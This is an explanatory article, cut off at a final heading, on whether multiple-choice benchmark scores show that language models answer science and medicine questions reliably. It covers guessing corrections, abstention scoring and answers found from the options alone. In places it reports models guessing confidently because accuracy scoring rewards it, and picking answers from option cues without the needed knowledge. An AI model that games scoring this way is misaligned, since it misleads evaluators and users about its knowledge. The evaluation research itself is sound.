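# Whether multiple-choice accuracy shows that language models answer factual questions reliably in science and medicine

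## What a multiple-choice score records and what it is used to predict

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to what people type. People ask them about symptoms, drugs, chemistry and physics, and researchers build them into tools that search and summarise the scientific literature. To measure how much factual knowledge a model has, developers and outside evaluators usually give it an examination with a fixed list of questions, each with a few possible answers, one of which counts as correct. The share of questions it gets right is its multiple-choice accuracy. The best models now score above 95% on well-known examinations in medicine and science.

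Most people who ask a model a question, such as a patient asking about a rash, do not supply a list of possible answers. The multiple-choice score therefore serves as an indirect measure of how often the model answers correctly without listed options.

### Two questions in two formats

A multiple-choice question consists of a stem (the question text) and options (the listed answers). The key is the option that counts as correct, and the distractors are the wrong options. An open question, also called a free-response question, has only a stem, so the model must come up with the answer itself.

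The medical example below comes from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MedQA question set. The science example is a worked question from the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Stem (shortened) | A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. What is the most likely cause? | One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a fully recessive allele. In Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, what proportion of people carry the allele but should not develop the cancer? |
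| Options | Chlamydia trachomatis; systemic lupus erythematosus; Mycobacterium tuberculosis; Treponema pallidum | 1/400; 19/400; 20/400; 38/400 |
| Key | Chlamydia trachomatis | 38/400 |
| Distractors | The other three | The other three |
| Open question | The stem alone; the model must name the organism | The stem alone; the model must work out the number |

Removing the answer options changes the science question little. Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium means that the two versions of the gene combine at random. If the harmful allele has frequency q and the other has frequency p = 1 − q, then q² of people have two harmful copies and 2pq have exactly one. Here q² = 1/400, so q = 1/20, p = 19/20 and 2pq = 38/400, or 9.5%. The wrong options are the results of careless mistakes: 1/400 is q², 20/400 is q, and 19/400 is pq without the doubling. A model that makes one of these mistakes will therefore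 find its answer among the options.

The medical options give more help. Lupus is not an infection, tuberculosis is very unlikely to explain three days of symptoms after unprotected sex, and syphilis (Treponema pallidum) would more typically show as a sore. A candidate can therefore reach chlamydia by eliminating the rest. Without the options, the same candidate has to think of chlamydia and also weigh gonorrhoea and Mycoplasma genitalium, which the list leaves out. Recognising an answer takes enough knowledge to prefer it to three particular alternatives, whereas a model producing one has to choose it from everything it could have written.

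Some multiple-choice questions are underspecified without their options, meaning that they have no single correct answer or no clear level of detail. Another question on the Vals AI page gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. The shorter-lived state's energy is uncertain by a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one option, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is larger than that. Without the options, any sufficiently large difference would be correct.

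### The main question sets

MMLU is the broadest of the commonly used question sets. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students collected its 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Model reports frequently use MMLU as a headline indicator of general knowledge, according to Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin*.

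By 2024 the leading models all scored 86–87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They dropped the questions that most small models in a panel could answer, added science problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra distractors until most questions had ten options. Human experts then removed distractors that were in fact correct, which left 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options each. The experts also found that 350 of the questions taken from MMLU had the wrong answer marked as correct, so models had earned part of their MMLU scores by matching wrong answers.

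GPQA is smaller and more specialised. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. The version in common use, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs such tests independently, lists the 34% and 65% beside Diamond on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, but those figures are for the full set.

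Three sets cover medicine. MedQA's English part has 12,723 questions from real and mock US licensing examinations, including 1,273 for testing. Most are patient cases like the one above, and the researchers cut the questions to four options by deleting one wrong option at random. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 much shorter questions, each with four options, from Indian postgraduate entrance examinations and mock tests, where the top candidates average about 90%.

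*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is closer to a reading test. Its questions come from the titles of research articles, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The model receives the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Always answering "yes" scores 55.2%, and a human annotator scored 78%. Some studies, including *SEMA-RAG* (2026), withhold the abstract and make the system find its own evidence, so two scores labelled PubMedQA may come from different tasks.

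The table gives the best scores. The MedQA figure comes from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026), which covers 28 model configurations run in October 2026. The MMLU-Pro figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro* page, which doesn't seem to include the newest models. The MedMCQA and PubMedQA figures come from an aggregator, Wizwand's *SOTA Medical Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*. Its MedQA entry is three points below the best known result, so its other figures are probably low too.

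| Question set | Options | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4 | 96.86% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | Freyer and colleagues |
| MedMCQA | 4 | at least 90.4% | Wizwand |
| PubMedQA | 3 | at least 81.4% | Wizwand |
| MMLU | 4 | 87.4% in mid-2024 (GPT-4o) | Wang and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | 89.8% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | Artificial Analysis |

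According to Vals AI's *MedQA* page, almost all recent models score over 95% on the benchmark. Scores this high leave little room to tell models apart. Vals AI has stopped running both MedQA and GPQA Diamond on new releases.

### Why evaluators keep the format

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. This is still the main reason for using it. A program can mark a letter by comparing it with the key, but a person or another model has to decide whether "non-gonococcal urethritis" is close enough to "Chlamydia trachomatis". At the prices Freyer and colleagues paid, running the top-scoring model on the whole MedQA test costs about $1.10. Anyone can rerun the test, and human results on the same kind of exam are available for comparison.

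Extracting the letter from the model is less straightforward than marking it. The original MMLU procedure selects whichever of A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes an answer. Newer procedures let the model reason in text and then search that text for a letter. If the search fails, the MMLU-Pro program picks an option at random.

A multiple-choice score can depend heavily on whether the scoring program can read the model's answers. Vals AI's MedQA table lists Command R+ at 2.65%. Blind guessing would give about 25%, so the figure cannot measure medical knowledge, and Vals AI notes that the model sometimes left out the answer letter. The same table lists Llama 4 Maverick at 43.30%, while Freyer and colleagues measured 83.82%. Vals AI used a different sample of questions and inserted racial stereotypes into some of them, but neither difference is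 likely to explain a gap of forty points. A mismatch between the model's output and the scoring program seems a better explanation.

Refusals also affect the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model retried the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower score fairly describes what someone using only Fable 5 would get, but it is a much weaker measure of the model's knowledge.

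### Factual reliability

Factual reliability is how often a model's statements are true, and it includes whether the model declines to answer when it does not know. Giving correct short answers is the part of reliability most similar to a multiple-choice exam, but even there accuracy usually falls when the answer options are removed.

Longer text is even further from what a multiple-choice test measures. A reply to a patient may contain dozens of statements, and the test scores none of them. A model could correctly pick chlamydia on the test and then tell the patient the wrong dose of antibiotic. Small error rates also add up. If each statement independently had a 97% chance of being true, a reply of twenty statements would be free of errors only 54% of the time.

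The usual scoring discourages a model from abstaining (declining to answer), because a blank earns nothing and a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. Results in Freyer and colleagues show how far good abstention can diverge from accuracy. They tested 13 "decision models", which return one of the listed options and a probability for each instead of writing text. Kev 4B had the lowest accuracy, at 67.71%, while Solar Decide reached 82.64%. If each answered only when it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.90, Kev 4B would answer 199 of the 1,273 questions and get 3% of those wrong, while Solar Decide would answer 1,017 and get 11% wrong. Solar Decide's confident answers therefore deserve less trust than Kev 4B's, despite its higher accuracy overall, though it also answers about five times as many questions.

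### Three things a score may predict

People who cite a multiple-choice score may be using it to predict any of three things about open questions. The first is the percentage a model would get right. The second is only how models would rank against each other. The third is which particular questions a model would get right. Developers rely on this third prediction when they read through the missed items to find a model's weak subjects.

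Take three imaginary models that answer the same 100 questions in both formats:

| Model | Correct with options | Correct when open | Correct both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 68 |
| Q | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| R | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Multiple-choice scores rank P, Q and R in the same order as their accuracy on open questions. The scores overestimate that accuracy by 20 points for P and Q, and match it exactly for R. But R's score is the worst guide to individual questions. Of the 50 questions R answers correctly with options, it gets 20 wrong without them, and it answers another 20 correctly only without options.

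A multiple-choice score is often used to predict the percentage of questions a model would answer correctly without options. To test this, one can give the same model the same questions with and without options. Equal percentages would confirm the prediction. If the gap between them were constant, one could still use the score by subtracting the gap, but if it varied by model or subject, the score would be much less useful. Researchers often assume that the percentages match without testing it. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) pooled 41 studies of biomedical questions and found 90% accuracy for OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o1. It cites this result as support for using such models as supplementary study tools. That is reasonable for a student who pastes in a practice question with its options,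 but less so for one who asks the model to explain how a nerve injury causes a dropped wrist.

Testing whether multiple-choice scores predict how models rank requires many models and a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Kim and Yoon (2025) compared medical benchmark scores with 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models and found a correlation of 0.59, well below the correlations between the benchmarks themselves. Two multiple-choice tests can also rank models differently. In the Vals AI tables, o1 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on MedQA but 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond. A high correlation across a wide range of models can also hide disagreement about the order of the best ones, whose scores differ very little. In October 2026, the top two models on MedQA had 1,233 and 1,232 correct answers.

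**Single questions.** Overall percentages don't show whether a model that answers a question correctly with options will also answer it correctly without them. That requires comparing its answers to each question in both formats. Of the 80 questions Q gets right with options, it also gets 58 (73%) right when they are open; of the 20 it misses, it gets only 2 right. If those two rates were the same, a correct answer with options would not help predict the open answer to that question. The comparison has to exclude underspecified questions, which a model can get wrong even when it has the knowledge. It also needs repeated runs, because a model can change its answer between runs. When Freyer and colleagues asked Solar Decide identical questions three times, it chose the same option every time on only 92.3% of them.

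### What medical examiners found

Long before language models existed, medical educators debated whether multiple-choice tests accurately measure what students know. Newble and colleagues gave groups of students and doctors identical and equivalent tests of clinical knowledge in objective and free-response formats. Scores were significantly higher in the objective format every time, and the difference was larger for junior and less competent candidates than for the more competent doctors. They attributed this mainly to cueing, the help that the printed options give, and concluded that the written part of the final medical examination should consist mostly of free-response questions.

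The multiple-choice score therefore did not accurately measure how much human candidates knew, and no fixed correction would solve this. It could still rank them correctly. If the options add 20 points to a weak student's score and 5 to a strong student's, the gap between them shrinks by 15 points, but the strong student still scores higher if the original gap was more than 15 points.

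## How much guessing adds to a score

Listed options raise a score partly through luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and 1/k of the second, so its expected accuracy A is:

A = p + (1 − p)/k

Solving for p gives the chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 for a blind guesser and 1 for a perfect paper:

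p = (kA − 1)/(k − 1)

An older rule used by examiners gives the same result. It subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1 from the number of right answers. A blind guesser gets, on average, k − 1 answers wrong for each one right, so the subtracted term estimates the number of lucky guesses. With five options, the rule deducts a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* includes this scheme in its simulations. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) review this and other scoring methods in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*.

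The correction for guessing also puts questions with different numbers of options on one scale. An accuracy of 40%, for example, is well above chance with four options but below chance with two. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning in language models, uses the correction for this reason.

### Where the correction goes wrong

Take 100 four-option questions and a model that knows the answers to 60. Its score depends on what it does with the other 40.

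| What happens on the 40 unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guesses among four options | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| The model rules out two distractors, then guesses | 80 | 20 | 73.3 |
| The model firmly believes a distractor on 20 and guesses blindly on 20 | 65 | 35 | 53.3 |

The correction recovers the true figure of 60 only in the first row. In the second row, the model guesses 20 answers correctly, but the correction subtracts only 20/3, or about 7, based on its 20 wrong answers. The correction fails here because the model uses partial knowledge instead of guessing blindly. This model does know more than the one in the first row, so some of the extra credit is fair, but it still can't name the answer to any of those 40 questions. False beliefs cause the opposite error, because a model that confidently picks a distractor scores worse than one that guesses.

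Even where the correction is right on average, individual scores vary by luck. Forty blind guesses produce an average of ten correct answers, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the model in the first row would usually score between 65 and 75.

Blind guessing adds little to the scores of the best current models. GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.86% on MedQA falls to 95.8% after correcting for guessing, while the early GPT-3 result on MMLU falls from 43.9% to 25.2%. For PubMedQA, a better baseline is the 55.2% scored by always answering "yes", which is well above the 33% expected from blind guessing. An accuracy of 81.4% is only 58% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

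The correction also widens the gaps between models' scores but leaves their ranking unchanged when they all answer every question and every question has the same number of options. To change the ranking, examiners have to collect more information from each model or let it leave questions blank.

### A guessing rate for each question

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that many large examinations use, allows each question its own guessing rate. In the three-parameter model, the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers a question correctly is:

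P(θ) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the success rate rises with ability. The guessing parameter c is the success rate of candidates with very low ability. For a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a candidate with ability θ = −3 has a 29% chance of answering correctly, one with θ = 0 has a 62.5% chance, and one with θ = 2 has a 91% chance.

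The formula has the same form as the one for A above, but replaces 1/k with c, which statisticians estimate from candidates' answers. If two of the three distractors on a four-option question are absurd, c may be near 0.5, and if one distractor is very tempting, c may fall below 0.25. In the second row of the table, a guessing rate of 0.5 would give the right result: (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

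The three-parameter model gives each question a guessing parameter, c, which is the same for every candidate. Two language models of equal overall ability may differ in how well they eliminate distractors, and the three-parameter model has no term for that difference. Estimating c also requires many answers from weak candidates, and recent language models get so few MedQA questions wrong that their answers contain very little information about it. Evaluators could add older and smaller models, but those might guess differently from the ones they want to measure.

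### Asking for more than one letter

Another approach is to measure partial knowledge directly. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes a test of 31 models on 1,000 questions sampled from each of three sets, including MMLU. One scoring scheme used the classical penalty and let models abstain. In another, called elimination scoring, models listed every option they thought was wrong. Their score was the share of wrong options they eliminated, or zero if they eliminated the correct answer.

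The penalty made little difference. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the ranking of models under the penalty correlated at 0.94 with the ordinary ranking, while rewording the ordinary instructions gave a correlation of 0.93. On MMLU, most models scored within about three points of what they would have got by answering every question, though Command R+ lost about five points by abstaining. Under this penalty, a blind guess scores zero on average and a guess after ruling out one of four options earns an average of 1/9 of a mark, so a model with any partial knowledge should answer.

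Elimination scoring changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.80 on ARC. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Instruct had similar ordinary accuracy (87.9% and 86.1%), but their elimination scores were 86.3% and 73.1%. That gap may reflect a real difference in partial knowledge, but it may also reflect how readily each model strikes out options or how well it follows an unusual instruction. Llama 3.1 70B had an elimination score of 14.2% on both ARC and MMLU, although its ordinary accuracy differed by 13 points between them. This looks like a problem with the response format. Rephrasing the prompt also changed ordinary scores, raising Llama 3.1 405B from 68.9% to 79.4% on MMLU.

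A third scheme let models keep trying until they chose the correct answer, with less credit for each extra attempt. On ARC, for a subset of the models, the resulting ranking matched user votes on the LLM Arena website more closely than the ranking by ordinary accuracy did (0.86 against 0.79). But users vote for the answers they prefer, so their votes don't show whether the answers are true. The scheme also rewards guessing more, since a blind guesser with four options would average half marks.

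### One hundred options

Adding options is the simplest way to reduce lucky guesses. Going from four options to ten cuts the chance rate from 25% to 10%, although the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro can supply cues. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) lowers the chance rate to 1%.

The task was to find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced sentence in a list of Korean sentences. The researchers wrote 30 faulty sentences and placed each one among correct sentences, or distractors, in lists of 4 to 100 sentences. At each list length, they tested every faulty sentence 1,000 times, drawing new distractors and changing the order each time. The easy version used only simple distractors, while the full version drew from all levels of difficulty.

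| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.98% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

Lucky guesses cannot explain these drops. HyperCLOVAX-Think scored 92.6% with four options, or 90% after correcting for chance. If it had answered 90% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest, it would still have scored about 90% with a hundred options, but it scored 21%.

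A better explanation is that the longer list is harder, because the faulty sentence has to look worse than 99 others instead of three. If every comparison had the same independent risk of error, a model that scored 98.8% with four options would score 67% with a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better, at 85.7%, but small error rates on single comparisons clearly add up. Some models also stopped judging the sentences evenly. HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first 20 positions 71% of the time on the full version.

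Lee and Son added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text to test whether prompt length caused the drop in accuracy. This made little difference to the Gemini models and A.X-4.0. But HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy on the easy version varied by 47 points depending on the kind of padding and its position, so poor handling of long inputs may explain part of that model's collapse.

The method suits spelling because correct sentences are easy to find in bulk. A medical question rarely has 99 plausible wrong diagnoses. Even with only ten options per question, the experts who checked MMLU-Pro had to remove added distractors that were correct. The experiment is good evidence that a model can score high with four options and still be weak at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its method isn't a practical replacement for MedQA.

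### Several correct options

Allowing several correct options lowers the chance of guessing right without lengthening the list. If a candidate may tick any combination of five options, there are 31 possible answers (2⁵ = 32, minus the blank one), so a blind guesser has a 1 in 31 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 5 when exactly one option is correct. Partial knowledge still helps, but less. A candidate who is sure about three of the five options has four combinations left and a 25% chance of guessing the right one.

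*Error Direction of Large Language Models on Medical Multiple-Response Questions* (Ran, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.6 Flash, on the Chinese entrance examination for postgraduate clinical medicine. The models got 96.75% of the 1,344 single-answer questions right but only 84.23% of the 300 multiple-response questions. The multiple-response questions have four options each, so a random guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being right. If the single-answer questions also have four options, correcting both scores for chance leaves the gap at about 12.5 points, so guessing explains almost none of it.

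The number of judgements each question requires explains it much better. A single-answer question only requires the model to rank the correct option above the others, whereas a multiple-response question requires a separate decision on each option, and one mistake loses the mark. Ran and colleagues found that models wrongly selected 6.69% of the incorrect options and missed 3.57% of the correct ones. Questions had an average of 2.79 correct and 1.21 incorrect options, so independent errors at those rates would produce a score of about 83%, close to the actual result. The models therefore judged about 95% of individual options correctly, and the stricter format made the remaining errors visible.

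However, all-or-nothing marking gives no credit for partial knowledge. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Swiss licensing examination's practice material. The question asks where bruises on a six-year-old suggest abuse, and the correct answers are the back of the hand, the back, and behind the ears. GPT-4o chose the last two and correctly rejected the shins, but it scored zero despite judging three of the four places correctly. The five older models in the study averaged 51% on multiple-response questions and 77% on single-answer ones, but the study had only nine multiple-response questions.

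### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Adding options makes a guess less likely to be right, but guessing still has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", as long as a wrong answer scores no lower. This is also true of open questions if the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Developers select and tune models by benchmark scores, and a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

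Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The last column of this table gives the expected score for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

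| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The second row is the classical correction for four options, which amounts to telling a candidate to answer whenever it is more than 25% sure. For a question about a drug dose, most people would want a much higher threshold.

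The choice of scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, open-ended factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first. But if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. This suggests that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

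The same paper tests whether ordinary scoring discourages a simple fix. Each of four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer watching only accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the fix raised Grok 4's score from 0.22 to 0.26, and the other three models' scores also rose. The test shows that accuracy scoring gives developers an incentive to reject the fix, but not that any developer has rejected one because of a benchmark. Kalai and colleagues also trace part of the problem to an earlier stage, when models learn to predict text that mentions many facts only once.

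Models may also not follow the rule even when it is stated. The four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all of them, without the fix, scored worse than a model that never answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a more basic failure in small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which responded to the prompt's wording but hardly at all to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models still barely took the threshold into account when Moon's prompt gave the probability that a candidate answer was correct.

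A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model abstains on the questions it is likely to get wrong. The same caution applies to research-agent question sets that include an "insufficient information" option. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by estimating the model's confidence separately and applying the threshold themselves. In Moon's experiments, this method beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5 when he had calibrated the confidence estimates on the same questions. It did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.75 when he calibrated the estimates on one question set and applied them to another.

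Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to handle announced penalties perfectly and still guess when a patient simply asks what a rash might be.

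## What models can score without the question or the knowledge

A reader can often tell from the options alone which one the examiner meant to be right. The correction for guessing doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks blindly. To measure how much the options reveal, researchers hide the question and record choices-only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it sees only the options. If the options contained no clues, this accuracy would equal the blind-guessing rate.

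### How options give away the key

Here are two sets of options for the same medical question, with the stem left out. The key is C in both.

| | First version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Start insulin | Continue metformin through the scan and repeat the kidney test after 48 hours |
| B | Never give contrast dye to a patient with diabetes | Halve the metformin dose for 48 hours before the scan and 48 hours after it |
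| C | Stop metformin before the scan and restart it after 48 hours if kidney function is stable | Stop metformin before the scan and restart it after 48 hours if kidney function is stable |
| D | Reassure the patient | Stop metformin two weeks before the scan and restart it on the following day |

The missing stem asks what a doctor should do for a man with diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function who takes metformin and needs a CT scan with contrast dye. Someone with no medical training could pick C from the first version. C is by far the longest and most specific option, because an examiner has to make the correct answer precise enough to defend but can be less careful with the wrong ones. Option B contains "never", which is rarely right in medicine. B and C together also show that the question is about preparing a diabetic patient for a scan, which A and D hardly address.

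The rewritten version removes most of these cues, since all four options are similar in length and deal with the timing of one drug. A doctor who knows the usual advice could still pick C by working out what the question must have been, but that takes the knowledge the examiner wanted to test. The score therefore doesn't show whether a correct answer without the stem came from a badly written question or from real knowledge.

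Widely used question sets contain similar flaws. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give two examples from MMLU-Pro. A biology question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, and the correct answer lists many more components than any other option. A chemistry question asks for a change in entropy, and nine of its ten options end in the unit J/K, while the correct answer is 0, with no unit.

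A less visible cue is how much text exists about each option. For example, people have written far more about Paris than about Tallinn or Antananarivo. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured this by searching Wikipedia for the five passages most similar to a question's combined options, leaving out the stem. They then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. Always choosing the option with the most passages beat blind guessing by 0.9 to 9 points on all four sets of human-written questions they tried.

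The largest gain was on SciQ, a set of school science questions whose distractors came from crowd workers, mostly non-experts. The gain was only 2.4 points on a university's immunopharmacology examinations, so this cue is weak on its own. Language models may pick it up more easily than people do. When 106 volunteers guessed which option would be most widely recognised by the general public, they leaned, if anything, towards options with fewer passages. The method counts passages without having a language model answer questions, so it shows that the cue exists but not that models use it.

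### Scores from the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, introduced choices-only prompting for language models. They tested four open models, including LLaMA-2 70B, on MMLU, the school science set ARC, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, with only the options and the right letter, followed by a new set of options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model significantly beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter. The highest choices-only score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag.

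They then tested several explanations. To check for memorised answers, they gave the models the question with uninformative options, such as four copies of the correct answer or four blank lines. A model that had memorised the right letter would still have given it, but the models hardly ever beat the baseline. Memorisation of the exact letter is therefore an unlikely explanation, though looser kinds of memorisation remain possible. The researchers also had the models judge each option true or false on its own. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models must have gained something from comparing them. In some cases, the models could reconstruct the missing question.

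Newer models do the same without solved examples. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. All scored well above chance from the options alone, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and question set, and significantly improved accuracy with the question shown in 25.

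The written reasoning contained some shallow cues. One model justified its choice of 1.5 by calling it the "messiest" number on the list. More often, the models used their reasoning to recall facts about the options, eliminate false statements or guess the question. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but these samples passed some basic checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time.

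A model prompted with only the options may not use all the information they contain. To measure how much there is, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. They used a test's own training questions where these existed, and otherwise a random half of the test, then measured accuracy on questions left out of training. The last column below applies the correction for guessing.

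| Question set | Blind guessing | Trained classifier | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers prompted it with only the options and did not train it, so the options contain more information than the untrained model used. A low score from prompting is therefore poor evidence that the options don't give away the answer. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that its developers selected to reduce such flaws, and models score lower on it when prompted without the question. But the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

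TruthfulQA shows how hard the problem is to fix. Models could score well on the original version by picking the odd one out, so the developers released a second version with one right and one wrong answer per question. The classifier still picked the right answer 83% of the time.

### Distractors written by language models

MMLU-Pro's extra options lower the expected score from blind guessing, but the classifier scored slightly higher on it than on MMLU, at 41% compared with 39%. This is probably because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, while the correct answers came from people. A classifier that learns to recognise GPT-4-Turbo's style can therefore discard most of the wrong options without understanding them.

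A rough calculation shows that style could explain the classifier's score. If the classifier recognised all six added distractors on a ten-option question, then chose among the original four options as accurately as it did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the actual result. This doesn't prove that the classifier works this way, because MMLU-Pro also contains questions from other sources. HellaSwag fits the same pattern. It was the only one of the three sets in *Artifacts or Abduction* with human-written keys and model-written distractors, and it had the highest choices-only accuracy.

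A difference in authorship between the key and the distractors can't explain every case. The tool YourBench has a language model write the question and all the options from a document. On its imitation of MMLU, the classifier of Chandak and colleagues still reached 61%, compared with 39% on the original. One plausible explanation is that the model copies the key from the document but has to invent the distractors, and the invented ones have patterns that a classifier can learn.

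How much the options give away the answer also depends on which model writes the distractors. Zotos and colleagues had five models write new distractors for existing questions. On SciQ, the option with the most Wikipedia passages was correct 34% of the time with the original distractors and 38–39% of the time with distractors from three Qwen models. With distractors from Gemma 4 or GPT-OSS, the figure was about 20%, which is below chance. Those two models seem to have favoured distractors that are common in Wikipedia, which removes this cue or slightly reverses it, but they may have introduced other cues.

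### Questions about an organ that does not exist

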